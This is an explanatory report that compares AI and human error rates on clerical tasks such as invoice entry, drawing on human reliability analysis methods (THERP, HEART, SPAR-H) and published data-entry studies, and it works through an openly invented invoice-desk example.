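# Comparing AI and Human Error Rates on Clerical Tasks with Human Reliability Methods

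## Clerical errors and the basic ideas of human reliability analysis

Clerical errors are mistakes in the routine handling of information, such as a wrong digit in an account number, a payment under the wrong customer's name, or a total that does not add up. Now that AI systems do much of this work, their buyers and sellers want to know whether they make fewer mistakes than staff do. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a task and estimating how likely those errors are. Engineers developed it for weapons plants and nuclear power stations, where they faced a similar problem. They needed to know how often a competent person doing a known task under known conditions makes a mistake, and how often that mistake goes undetected.

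The International Standard Classification of Occupations, which statisticians use to sort jobs, puts clerical support workers in a group of their own. They "record, organize, store, compute and retrieve information", in the wording given in Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Major Group 4 Clerical Support Workers*. The task list for general office clerks, in Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4110 General Office Clerks*, includes sorting and filing, checking figures, preparing invoices, and transcribing information onto computers. (It also includes faxing, which dates it.)

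Clerical mistakes are better counted by operation than by job title, since one clerk does many different things in an hour. The operations are reading a document, copying something from it, looking up a record, coding an item into a category, calculating, matching one record against another, and filing the result. Each goes wrong in its own way. For example, a clerk who copies an invoice total correctly may still match it to the wrong order.

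AI systems now do most of these operations. The consumer-goods company Unilever receives roughly 20 million orders a year, about 2 million of which still arrive as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and photos of paper forms. According to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026), a trade-press report, five AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) read, check and enter such orders in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. Similar systems are on general sale. Bacudo's *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (2026) describes a suite of agents that extract data from invoices, match invoices to purchase orders, reconcile transactions and request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. These systems are promoted for their speed and scope, neither of which measures how often they make errors.

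To judge such a system, a buyer needs to know the error rate of the people who did the work before, and there are two easy ways to get it wrong. The first is to assume, without noticing, that the clerk made no errors. A manager who finds sixty wrong fields in a week of AI output may treat them as reasons not to buy, forgetting that nobody ever counted the clerk's errors. Engineers made the same assumption long before AI. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, wrote that most equations for system reliability assumed no loss from human error.

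A terrible clerk is just as misleading a baseline, and it favors anyone selling software. *AI for Accounts Payable* (Arntén, 2026) lists inaccuracy among the problems of handling invoices by hand. Clerks do make mistakes, but "inaccuracy" could describe a clerk who gets one field in twenty wrong or one in five thousand. A system that makes fewer errors than the first clerk may make far more than the second. Even a measured rate can mislead. Swain warned that university experiments often aim for high error rates, because frequent errors let the experimenter reach a significant result with fewer subjects. He thought rates in ordinary operation were often at least a hundred times lower. A vendor who quoted such an experiment as "the human error rate" could therefore greatly overstate how often working clerks make mistakes.

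### From weapons assembly to a general method

HRA began at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Course slides from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, date the first analysis to the 1950s, when Sandia studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes the later history. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). For the rest of the decade he and his colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 Swain met the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, and they discussed using THERP in nuclear power. WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor safety, used the technique. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC refined THERP and published the new version in 1983 as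 a handbook, which was central to its work on plant safety.

Other industries followed, including oil and air traffic control. Boring cites a 2009 review that identified 39 distinct methods. SPAR-H is a simplified method derived from THERP, while HEART starts from broad types of task and adjusts for bad conditions. The field is still active, and the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026) is a new guide for safety professionals.

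Human reliability methods follow much the same general procedure, which starts with breaking the task into steps. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, told analysts to visit the plant and question operators until they could do the task themselves, or at least fully follow someone else doing it. For each step, the analyst lists what could go wrong, such as the worker skipping the step or doing it to the wrong object. The analyst gives each possible error a probability, then raises or lowers it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or poor layout. The analyst also judges whether failing at one step makes failure at another more likely. Finally, the analyst estimates the chance of catching each error and calculates a total error probability for the whole task. Bell and Swain left the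 analysis of checks until late because it is unnecessary if the task looks safe enough with every error uncorrected.

In one of Swain's examples from 1963, which resembles office work, a radio operator reads a five-digit code off a form and speaks it twice to a pilot. Swain assumed that the form was correct and that the rest of the message was second nature to the operator, so an error could occur only in reading the code or saying it. From a table of experimental data, he estimated the chance of reading it correctly as 0.9985 and the chance of saying it correctly as 0.9994. Their product is 0.9979, so the chance of an error is about 0.002, or 2 in 1,000. If that is too high, a second operator can listen for mistakes. Swain assumed, based on studies of factory inspectors, that the listener would miss 15% of them. The chance that a wrong code goes out and neither operator notices is then 0.002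 × 0.15 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

Swain acknowledged that such figures are rough. When Sandia compared predictions from the same data with actual error rates in factory assembly and inspection, the predictions were off by up to a factor of three or four, and the laboratory claimed accuracy only to within a factor of five. Its analysts also recorded the stress, surroundings, motivation and training they had assumed, because the error rate for a rested, trained operator is little help in predicting the rate for a tired beginner.

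### Errors, opportunities and recovery

HRA's standard definition of human error, which Boring and Gertman (2016) taught to the regulator's staff in *P-203*, is any action that exceeds some limit of acceptability. It includes failing to act when action is necessary but excludes sabotage. The limit comes from the work, so calling an action an error does not blame the worker, and the same keystrokes can be an error in one office and harmless in another. For example, typing "Ltd" for "Limited" in a supplier's name is an error if the accounts software pays only on an exact match, but not if it treats the two as the same supplier. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that no universal definition of human error exists, and this variation between offices is one reason why. When comparing clerks with AI, holding both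 to the same limit matters more than which limit the office picks.

An opportunity for error is one occasion on which a defined error could happen. The human error probability (HEP) is the chance of that error each time someone does the task. Where an office has records, the estimate is a fraction:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

The denominator needs as much care as the error count. If a clerk enters 500 invoices, each with one date among its ten fields, and gets five dates wrong, the HEP for dates is 5 ÷ 500, or 0.01. Dividing by all 5,000 fields would give 0.001, which understates the HEP for dates by a factor of ten. The HEP is a probability per opportunity for error, not a rate per hour. A system that finishes an order in 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes can make ten times as many errors an hour with the same HEP.

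Nuclear analysts can seldom estimate this fraction from experience. Serious events at plants are rare, as Boring points out, so analysts have often relied on expert judgement. The fraction is easier to measure in offices, because staff at a busy desk have thousands of opportunities for error every week and anyone who checks their work can count the errors.

Many errors do no harm. An error is recovered if a person or device finds and corrects it before it does harm, and unrecovered otherwise. *Human reliability analysis* (Energy Institute, 2011) gives the example of a crane crew moving a container over a production area full of flammable gas. Colour codes and a supervisor's signature are meant to stop the crew from using a sling too weak for the load. If they fail, the crew still has a chance to recover the error, because it begins with a half-metre test lift that should reveal a weak sling.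 A key that locks the crane at slow speed should stop the crew from swinging the load too fast, but once the container hits the pipework, the error cannot be recovered.

Xiao and colleagues divide recovery into detection, indication and correction. In an office, for example, someone might notice that a supplier's statement disagrees with the ledger (detection), trace the difference to one field on one invoice (indication), and change the field (correction). Noticing the difference is not enough to recover from the error. A silent error, which gives no sign of itself, may not even be detected.

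### An invoice desk

Suppose a desk enters 1,000 invoices a week, each with ten fields such as supplier, date, amount and account number. That makes 10,000 opportunities for error. A clerk gets 100 of the fields wrong and an AI system gets 60 wrong. The numbers for this desk are invented throughout this report. The clerk's human error probability (HEP) is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. The same fraction for the AI system is 0.6%.

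A seller would advertise "1% against 0.6%", or perhaps "40% fewer errors". The clerk's 1% is at the weak end of the normal range, since Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The AI system may well be the better choice, but the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.7. Swain allowed for a factor of five in his own predictions, so an estimate of the clerk's error rate at that level of accuracy could not decide the matter. Someone has to count the errors, and even a perfect count leaves a good deal out.

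An error rate counts a harmless misspelling of a street name the same as a wrong account number that sends money to a stranger. Swain accounted for this difference by multiplying the probability of an error, P, by the probability F that the error leads to a failure that matters. Over n independent operations, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − FP)ⁿ. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the clerk's wrong fields misdirects a payment, and 2 in 1,000 of the AI system's. Over the week's 10,000 fields, the clerk then has a 9.5% chance of misdirecting at least one payment, and the AI system has an 11.3% chance even though it makes 40% fewer errors.

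The two percentages also don't show how the errors were spread across documents, or whether the clerk and the software processed the same ones. A hundred wrong fields could mean a hundred invoices with one wrong field each, or ten invoices with every field wrong, and correcting them would take quite different work. If the software got clean PDFs and the clerk got photographs of crumpled paper, the comparison would mostly reflect the quality of the documents.

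Checking can reverse the ranking. Suppose the clerk's 100 errors are a raw count, and a colleague normally checks the entries before anyone pays. If the colleague misses 15% of the errors, as Swain assumed of the listening radio operator, 15 wrong fields a week remain. The clerk then ranks ahead of the AI system, which has 60 unchecked errors. The office would have to make sure the colleague actually checks the entries. Bell and Swain warned analysts never to assume that a required action always happens.

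Finally, the firm can't tell from the two error rates whether the clerk and the AI system make mistakes on the same fields, which it needs to know if it plans to use one to check the other. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on an average of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 = 0.6 fields a week. If both misread the same smudged scans, all 60 of the AI system's errors could be among the clerk's 100. Swain had the same concern about the two radio operators. Treating their errors as independent would have meant squaring 0.002, for an error rate of 4 in a million. He thought people who monitor a colleague tend to assume that the colleague is right, and he estimated the rate at 3 in 10,000, which is 75 times higher.

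## How reliability handbooks estimate a human error rate

When an office has never counted its clerks' errors, an analyst can estimate their error rate from published values. THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all multiply a base error probability by factors for the working conditions, but THERP divides the work most finely. It has separate values for reading a number and writing it down, whereas HEART sorts all human work into nine types of task and SPAR-H into two.

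### THERP

An analyst using THERP finds the closest entry for each subtask in the handbook's tables and adjusts it for stress and experience. Swain and Guttmann (1980) compiled the tables in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* mainly for plant work such as opening valves and answering alarms, but some of the subtasks also occur in offices. The values below come from this 1980 draft of the 1983 handbook. The ranges allow for differences between people and between plants, and for Swain and Guttmann's own uncertainty.

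| Subtask | Error probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number from a digital display | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Reading an analog meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Reading a value off a graph | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Recording a reading of more than three digits | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Writing an item incorrectly in a list or procedure | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Doing simple arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |

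Suppose the clerk at the invoice desk reads the amount 4,312.50 on one screen and types it into another. The chances of misreading it and of mistyping it are 0.001 each, so the chance of a wrong amount is about 0.002. If all 10,000 of the week's fields were like this one, the clerk would get about 20 wrong. If the clerk must also add up several lines to find the amount, the chance of an error rises to about 0.012, most of it from the arithmetic.

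These values apply to experienced people who are busy enough to stay alert but not under strain. For step-by-step work under moderately high stress, Swain and Guttmann doubled the values for an experienced person and quadrupled them for a novice, meaning anyone with less than six months in the job. For work that calls for decisions as a situation unfolds, they multiplied the values by five for an experienced person and by ten for a novice. They also doubled the values for very low stress, because people with too little to do stop paying attention.

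In a month-end rush, the chance of a wrong amount would therefore be 0.004 for an experienced clerk and 0.008 for a new one. A buyer who compares an AI system with temporary staff at month-end will think better of it than one who compares it with the regular clerk in a quiet week.

The handbook also gives error rates for spoken instructions, which clerks often receive. A person forgets a single spoken instruction about 1 time in 1,000, but someone given five has a 1 in 10 chance of forgetting any particular one. Writing the instructions down returns the rate to 1 in 1,000, not counting mistakes made in writing them. An office that passes on its exceptions orally ("hold anything from this supplier, code that one to marketing") could lose far more accuracy to forgotten instructions than to typing errors.

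All these values count an error even if the person corrects it at once. Swain and Guttmann gave the example of a driver who has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to insert the car key upside down. Someone who starts the car three times a day will do this about once a month and correct it every time. A clerk who hits the wrong key and backspaces makes the same sort of error. Comparing a THERP base value with the wrong fields in an AI system's finished output therefore counts typos that the clerk had already corrected. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate separately how many errors people catch, allowing for dependence, the tendency of one failure to make another more likely.

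### HEART

HEART takes less time. The ergonomist Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985, and Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe it as suitable for any industry in which human reliability matters. The analyst first picks one of the nine generic task types, each of which has a base probability. Next comes a list of 38 error-producing conditions, HEART's name for performance shaping factors that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it could raise the probability of error. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

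error probability = generic task value × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

The bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals the full multiplier when the proportion is 1.

Typing an invoice field seems to match the generic task that Williams described as routine, highly practiced, rapid and needing little skill, which has a base value of 0.02. Suppose the clerk is in a slight hurry and the phone rings now and then. Time pressure has a multiplier of 11, and the analyst judges that a tenth of its full effect is present, so its bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Distraction has a multiplier of 4, and the analyst sets its proportion at 0.2, so its bracket is (4 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. The estimate is 0.02 × 2 × 1.6 = 0.064, or 640 wrong fields a week, compared with 100 for the clerk in the invented example.

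Another analyst might choose a different generic task for the same work. If the clerk is skilled, motivated and has time to fix mistakes, the closest match is a completely familiar, well-designed routine task, with a value of 0.0004. If the clerk is distracted, the closest match is a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention, with a value of 0.09.

| Generic task | Base value | Wrong fields in 10,000 | With the time pressure and distraction above |
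|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, well-designed, routine | 0.0004 | 4 | 13 |
| Routine, practiced, rapid | 0.02 | 200 | 640 |
| Simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 900 | 2,880 |

The highest base value is 225 times the lowest, and all three could apply to someone typing invoices. The AI system's 60 errors are fifteen times as many as the first clerk would make and a fifteenth as many as the third would make. A vendor could make clerks look bad by choosing the bottom row, without inventing a number.

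By comparison, the two conditions together change the estimate by a factor of only 3.2. Applying them may also count the same thing twice, since the task descriptions already include "rapid" and "scant attention". The proportions are also a matter of judgement, and an analyst who put time pressure at a half instead of a tenth would multiply the estimate by 6 instead of 2.

Several other conditions are common in offices. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3. That might apply where one screen uses "date" for the day the supplier issued the invoice and another uses it for the day the clerk entered it. Boredom has a multiplier of only about 1.4. Bell and Williams proposed a multiplier of 1.2 for every 24 hours without sleep.

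They also added a condition for the time of day. People are most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00, a difference of a factor of about 2.4. There is some evidence of a dip after lunch, between 14:00 and 15:00, which contributes a factor of about 1.3. These figures are provisional and draw on laboratory, field and accident studies. If they hold for clerical work, the time of day should matter little in an office that closes at five, but staff who enter invoices overnight at a processing center may have a noticeably higher error rate than they would by day.

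### SPAR-H

In SPAR-H, the analyst makes only one choice about the task itself, which is whether it is diagnosis or action. An online guide, *SPAR-H*, lists a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means understanding what is happening and deciding what to do, and 0.001 for action, which means carrying out a known procedure. Typing a field is an action, so a clerk in ordinary conditions would get 10 of the 10,000 fields wrong. Working out which of two similarly named suppliers sent an invoice is a diagnosis, so its base error rate is ten times as high.

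The analyst then multiplies the base value by eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. An ordinary condition has a multiplier of 1. Unlike HEART's error-producing conditions, these factors can lower the estimate when conditions are good.

Simple multiplication can produce nonsense when several conditions are bad. Suppose the clerk has barely enough time to identify the supplier (×10), is under high stress (×2), and has to use a badly designed screen (×10). The factors multiply to 200, and 0.01 × 200 is 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which F is the product of all eight factors:

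error probability = (base value × F) ÷ [base value × (F − 1) + 1]

Here that is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. However large F becomes, the result stays below 1.

For the same field in ordinary conditions, THERP's estimate is 0.002, HEART's most natural match is 0.02, and SPAR-H's value is 0.001. In a week of 10,000 such fields, that would mean 20, 200 or 10 errors, and an office would have to count its own errors to know which was closest.

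### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that most of their values were "derived data", meaning that they had extrapolated them from measurements that were sometimes only marginally related, or had used their own judgement. They regretted having to rely on judgement, but thought that somebody had to make a start.

To estimate the error rate for reading and recording a number, the handbook task closest to data entry, Swain and Guttmann drew on an experiment in which people read four-digit digital clocks as fast as they could and wrote down the time from memory. The participants made 4 errors in 800 trials, a rate of 0.005. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that a plant operator would have time to look again, so they put the chance of a reading error at no more than 0.001.

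For recording, they used data from skilled machinists who had copied six-digit numbers from their own handwriting onto a form, with an error rate of 0.004. Subtracting 0.001 for reading left 0.003. They judged this too pessimistic, because the machinists were in the middle of a series of calculations and were not paying particular attention to the copying, and settled on 0.001. The combined value of 0.002 for reading and recording is half the machinists' rate. It may suit an operator who writes down one reading without hurry and can check it again, but a clerk who enters invoices between phone calls is more like the machinists.

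The handbook's value for arithmetic, 0.01, is closer to its evidence. It is rounded from the error rate of twelve inspectors who measured the positions of holes in a steel plate and worked out the coordinates, making 9 errors in 698 opportunities, or about 0.013. In earlier studies, university students had error rates of about 0.002 per digit in addition, subtraction and division, while naval cadets had rates of 0.007 for addition and 0.016 for subtraction. Counting errors per digit gives a lower rate than counting them per answer. At 0.002 per digit, a six-digit answer would be wrong about 1.2% of the time.

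Some estimates rest on evidence from very different tasks. For extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann assumed an error probability of 0.25 for everyone instead of applying a multiplier, and they based it on two studies. In the first, which used reports from aircraft commanders who had survived in-flight emergencies, 15% of the critical actions had been ineffective. In the second, army recruits tried to repair a radio while believing that artillery shells were landing closer and closer. Their performance fell by 33%, largely because 8 of the 24 ran away. Swain and Guttmann expected reactor operators to do worse than the aircrews and better than the recruits, so they chose a number in between.

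The handbook also leaves out much of what clerks now do. It does not cover the use of computer systems and video readouts, which is now nearly all of an invoice clerk's job. It gives no value for errors of judgement either, because there were too few cases to estimate one. It can therefore be used to estimate the error rate for copying an account number, but not for deciding whether a dinner counts as travel or entertainment.

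The plants' own incident reports could not fill these gaps, because they leave out errors that people caught in time and rarely show how often anyone did the task correctly. An office's file of supplier complaints has the same two defects. It might record five wrong payments from a year in which clerks made and corrected hundreds of mistakes.

Bell and Williams more recently reviewed some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources to check whether HEART's multipliers were still valid. They kept only studies that had at least ten participants in each condition, used people representative of the working population, and reported errors rather than, for example, reaction times. Only 180 papers met these criteria. For each of HEART's error-producing conditions, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case.

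They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because a condition passed if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence challenged it. For a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, for instance, they found no systematic research and kept the original multiplier. The multiplier for having more people on a job than it needs rests on two older studies and one newer one, in which learner drivers were more likely to fail their test when another learner was in the car. Williams also had a stake in the result because he invented HEART and owned a company that co-funded the review with Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

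*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced SPAR-H's multipliers to THERP's tables where these had a suitable entry, and to expert judgement otherwise. If the two methods agree on a clerk's error rate, that is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

### Tests against real errors

Not all evaluations of these methods test the error rates they produce. The NRC, for example, drew on its 2005 list of good practices to review the strengths, limitations and data sources of the main methods. Such a review can show that a method ignores dependence, but not whether an estimated rate of 0.001 should have been 0.005.

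The British researcher Barry Kirwan tested the accuracy of such estimates in work published in 1996 and 1997. Thirty assessors each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks for which Kirwan had real error rates. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a method from the nuclear reprocessing industry. For 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the real rates. About 72% of all estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate.

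That is a respectable result for a nuclear safety study, where the probabilities of different errors can range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. It is little help in comparing the clerk with the AI system on invoices, because their error rates differ by a factor of only 1.7. If a clerk's real error rate were 1%, any estimate from 0.1% to 10% would count as a success by this standard, and more than a quarter of estimates would fall outside even that range.

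In the international HRA empirical study, teams of analysts used various methods to predict how control-room crews would cope with simulated accidents, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator. The study compared these predictions with the crews' performance in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Bell and Williams cite it among the studies that found HEART's estimates broadly in line with known data. But only fourteen crews took part in the ruptured-tube scenarios, so a single failure would give a rate of 7%. The study could therefore show whether analysts knew which actions were hard, but it could hardly check a claim that operators fail 1 time in 1,000.

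The NRC has since tried to base the field's methods on better evidence. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft for the agency by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, says that many conventional methods had no strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. It sorts evidence from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement into 27 tables. Twenty of these each cover a single influence on performance, such as task complexity, noise or mental fatigue. Another lists the lowest recorded error rates, which people reach under the best conditions.

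The NRC published the final database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July. That January, an NRC memo also announced a report in which analysts evaluated IDHEAS-ECA, the method that uses the data, and recommended improvements. For a clerical task, the database is still a better starting point than the 1980 tables because an analyst can look for experiments that resemble the task instead of accepting a value already adjusted for a control room.

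Critics usually object that the absolute values from all these methods are unreliable, and the evidence largely supports this. Defenders reply that analysts seldom need an exact value. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities should be good enough to compare the merits of equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. Bell and Williams likewise wrote that the size of the effects of HEART's conditions is still in question, but not whether the conditions have an effect or which matter more.

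The reply holds when both sides of a comparison are human. In the HEART example, removing the time pressure halves the error rate, while removing the distraction cuts it by three-eighths. These reductions are the same whether the base value is 0.0004 or 0.09, because any mistake in the base value affects both options equally. The office should therefore deal with the time pressure first, provided that the analyst judged the two proportions sensibly. The mistake no longer cancels out when a clerk is compared with an AI system, because HEART has no generic task for software. The buyer would be comparing a rough estimate for the clerk with a measured rate for the machine, so a tenfold error in the estimate would make the comparison wrong by a factor of ten.

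### A handbook value as an office baseline

These methods can still be useful for clerical work. Bell and Williams mention a 2012 study in which Chadwick and Fallon applied HEART to data-entry errors in a critical nursing task in radiotherapy. A hospital cannot wait for enough harmful mistakes to calculate a rate, and it can gain a lot by learning which conditions make a wrong entry more likely. An estimate that is off by a factor of three may be accurate enough for that purpose, but an accounts department choosing between a clerk and an AI system needs a more exact figure.

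Handbook values are useful for checking whether a claimed error rate is plausible. Suppose a vendor says that people get 10% of invoice fields wrong. THERP's value for reading and recording a number is 0.002, rising only to 0.008 for a novice under moderately high stress. To reach 10% with HEART, the analyst would have to assume that the clerk is barely paying attention or is working in bad conditions. The buyer should therefore ask where the 10% came from. It may be the share of invoices with at least one wrong field. If errors are independent, a clerk who gets 1% of fields wrong will make at least one error on nearly 10% of ten-field invoices.

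Working through one of these methods also gives an analyst a list of details to record before any test: who does the work, how experienced they are, what time of day it is, how fast they work, what kind of document they work from, and whether the count includes mistakes they correct themselves.

A handbook value is enough to choose between a clerk and an AI system only if their error rates are enormously different. If the AI system got a third of all plain typed amounts wrong, nobody would need to count the clerk's errors. But if the AI system's error rate is 0.6% and the clerk's might be 0.1% or 2%, someone has to count them. Swain and Guttmann repeat a remark by Jens Rasmussen, who compared a book like theirs to a handbook of surgery for a ship's captain. The captain can do quite a lot with it, but some things require a surgeon. An office usually doesn't have to rely on a handbook alone,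 because a colleague can count the clerk's errors.

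## What studies of human clerical work have measured

Many counts of clerical errors come from clinical research, where staff copy patients' details from forms and medical records into databases, much as a clerk enters invoices. Researchers have good reason to count these errors, since enough of them can hide the effect of a treatment that works. The error rates they report vary enormously.

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) collected results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. Even with outliers removed, the error rates ranged from 2 to 2,784 wrong fields per 10,000, or 0.02% to almost 28%. Much of the difference depended on how people got the data into the database.

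| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest results, per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction: finding the data in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 2 to 358 |
| Single entry: one person types from a form | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 4 to 650 |
| Double entry: two people type separately and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 4 to 33 |

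The invoice desk would get 29 fields a week wrong at the pooled error rate for single entry, and 657 at the rate for abstraction. The AI system's 60 errors look poor or excellent depending on which rate is used for comparison.

The narrow interval for single entry is for the average across studies. Individual results ranged from 0.04% to 6.5%, so one office's error rate can be far from that average. Garza and colleagues also suspected that published rates are too low, because researchers are more likely to report a low error rate than a high one. Only eight of the papers compared methods under some sort of control, and most of the papers just gave a rate while reporting a clinical study. The scanning results come from software that is now at least 18 years old, so they don't show how accurate current AI systems are.

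### Typing from a form

Some projects did much better than the average for single entry. *Quality of Data Entry* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared several ways of entering questionnaires from 200 randomly chosen patients. Typing them once produced 0.37 errors per 1,000 fields, or 0.037%. The invoice desk would make about four errors a week at that rate.

The Type 1 Diabetes Genetics Consortium, an international research project, tested its typists before letting them start. According to *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, it certified 22 people, two of whom had to retake the test because their accuracy was below 99.5%. Every quarter, staff at the coordinating center retyped a 5% sample of the forms and compared it with the original entries. They found errors in 0.1% of fields. If more than 0.5% of the fields on any type of form were wrong, the local staff had to recheck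 every form of that type from the quarter. This rule gave the typists a strong incentive to be careful, which many office clerks lack.

Error rates also vary by type of field. An analysis in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials covered a trial with 229,152 variables, in which double entry revealed 950 errors, a rate of 0.41%, mostly in text fields. Clerks entering invoices could likewise make more errors in suppliers' names and descriptions of goods than in dates and amounts, so a test that covers only amounts may understate their error rate.

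Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of data entry, trained them, and had each of them enter 30 data sheets. One group typed everything once. The second used visual checking, typing everything once and then comparing the screen with the paper. The third used double entry, typing everything twice so that mismatches would reveal errors. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing once without checking.

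An earlier version of the experiment tested 215 students who had never done data entry. Students who typed once got 0.92% of fields wrong, those who checked visually got 0.81% wrong, and those who typed twice got 0.03% wrong. On the invoice desk, those rates would mean 92, 81 and 3 wrong fields a week. Double entry took 48 minutes on average, compared with 37 for visual checking and 31 for single entry.

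These averages leave out six students who made gross mistakes. Five of them typed whole sections of the form in the wrong order, and each produced about 130 values outside the permitted range. An ordinary student who typed the data once made fewer than 12 errors in the whole session. A clerk who misunderstands which date belongs in which box could likewise do more damage in a morning than ordinary typing slips do in a week, and an average that excludes such cases would not include that damage.

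The students' error rate for single entry is about nine times that of the certified staff. Training probably explains part of the gap, but the forms, the incentives and the ways of counting errors also differed. New staff also need time to improve. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six or seven months to settle. Swain and Guttmann counted workers as novices for about the same length of time. After that, the trial's staff still made many more errors on some types of form than on others.

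Experience does not guarantee accuracy, however. *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture* compared the entry of tuberculosis records in Cambodia and Viet Nam, using the same on-screen form. The median record took 90 seconds in Cambodia and 31 in Viet Nam, but 6% of the Cambodian records had an error and 39% of the Vietnamese ones did. The study concluded that professional data entry teams seem to work faster and make more errors. It covered only two countries, so other differences between the teams or the registers could have contributed. A buyer who measures a clerk's error rate should still record the clerk's speed, because the clerk may have been able to make fewer errors by slowing down.

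Rates also vary widely within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four sites that used the same system and entered more than a million values each. Double entry revealed errors in 0.015% of the values at Gambissara and 2.12% at Dioro, a rate about 140 times as high. The errors at Dioro were heavily clustered, with 22,479 of them in the records of 678 people, or about 33 per affected person. More than half of the people at that site had no errors in their records.

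Error rates also varied between districts in a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* gives an average error rate of 0.7% of fields in the records of individuals. But in the Ariyalur district 64% of those records had at least one error, while in Erode the share rounded to zero. An error rate measured in Erode would have been far too low for Ariyalur, even though staff in both districts were filling in the same fields for the same survey. An office with several clerks should expect differences too, and should not treat the best or worst clerk's error rate as typical.

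### What checking does to a published rate

Some published rates count errors in the first typing, and others count only the errors left after correction. The students in the first group had an error rate of 0.92% with no formal check. A firm that types everything twice could accurately report a much lower rate even if its typists were no better.

In *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index*, thirteen volunteers entered paper surveys, and a different person entered each survey the second time. The error rate was 1.02%. If this is the share of fields on which the two entries differed, and the volunteers were equally accurate, each of them got only about 0.5% of fields wrong, because either person could have caused a mismatch. The true rate could be higher, since comparing the entries would not reveal fields on which both people made the same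 mistake.

For the same reason, an error rate of zero after double entry may not mean perfect data. The four West African sites reported final rates of 0% after a supervisor corrected the errors that double entry had revealed, which means that no known errors remained. If both typists had read a badly written 1 as a 7, the mistake would have stayed in the database.

Estimates of how much double entry reduces errors also vary. In the pooled results of Garza and colleagues, the error rate for double entry is about half that for single entry. In the study by Paulsen and colleagues, double entry reduced the error rate by a factor of eight, from 0.37 to 0.046 per 1,000 fields, and in the student experiment the factor was about 30. The pooled figures mostly compare different projects, and those that used double entry may have had more difficult forms. The student experiment is better evidence of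 the effect of double entry because students were randomly assigned to a method. Its result applies most directly to beginners, who have the most errors to remove.

An office whose clerks check their own typing on screen should therefore not assume that this has removed many errors.

### Reading, interpreting and sorting

Abstraction has by far the highest pooled error rate, at 6.57%. A person typing from a form only has to copy what is in each box, but someone abstracting a medical record might find three blood pressure readings from different days and have to decide which one the study requires. Invoice clerks face the same problem when a document shows a delivery date, an invoice date and a due date, and the accounts system has a field labelled only "date".

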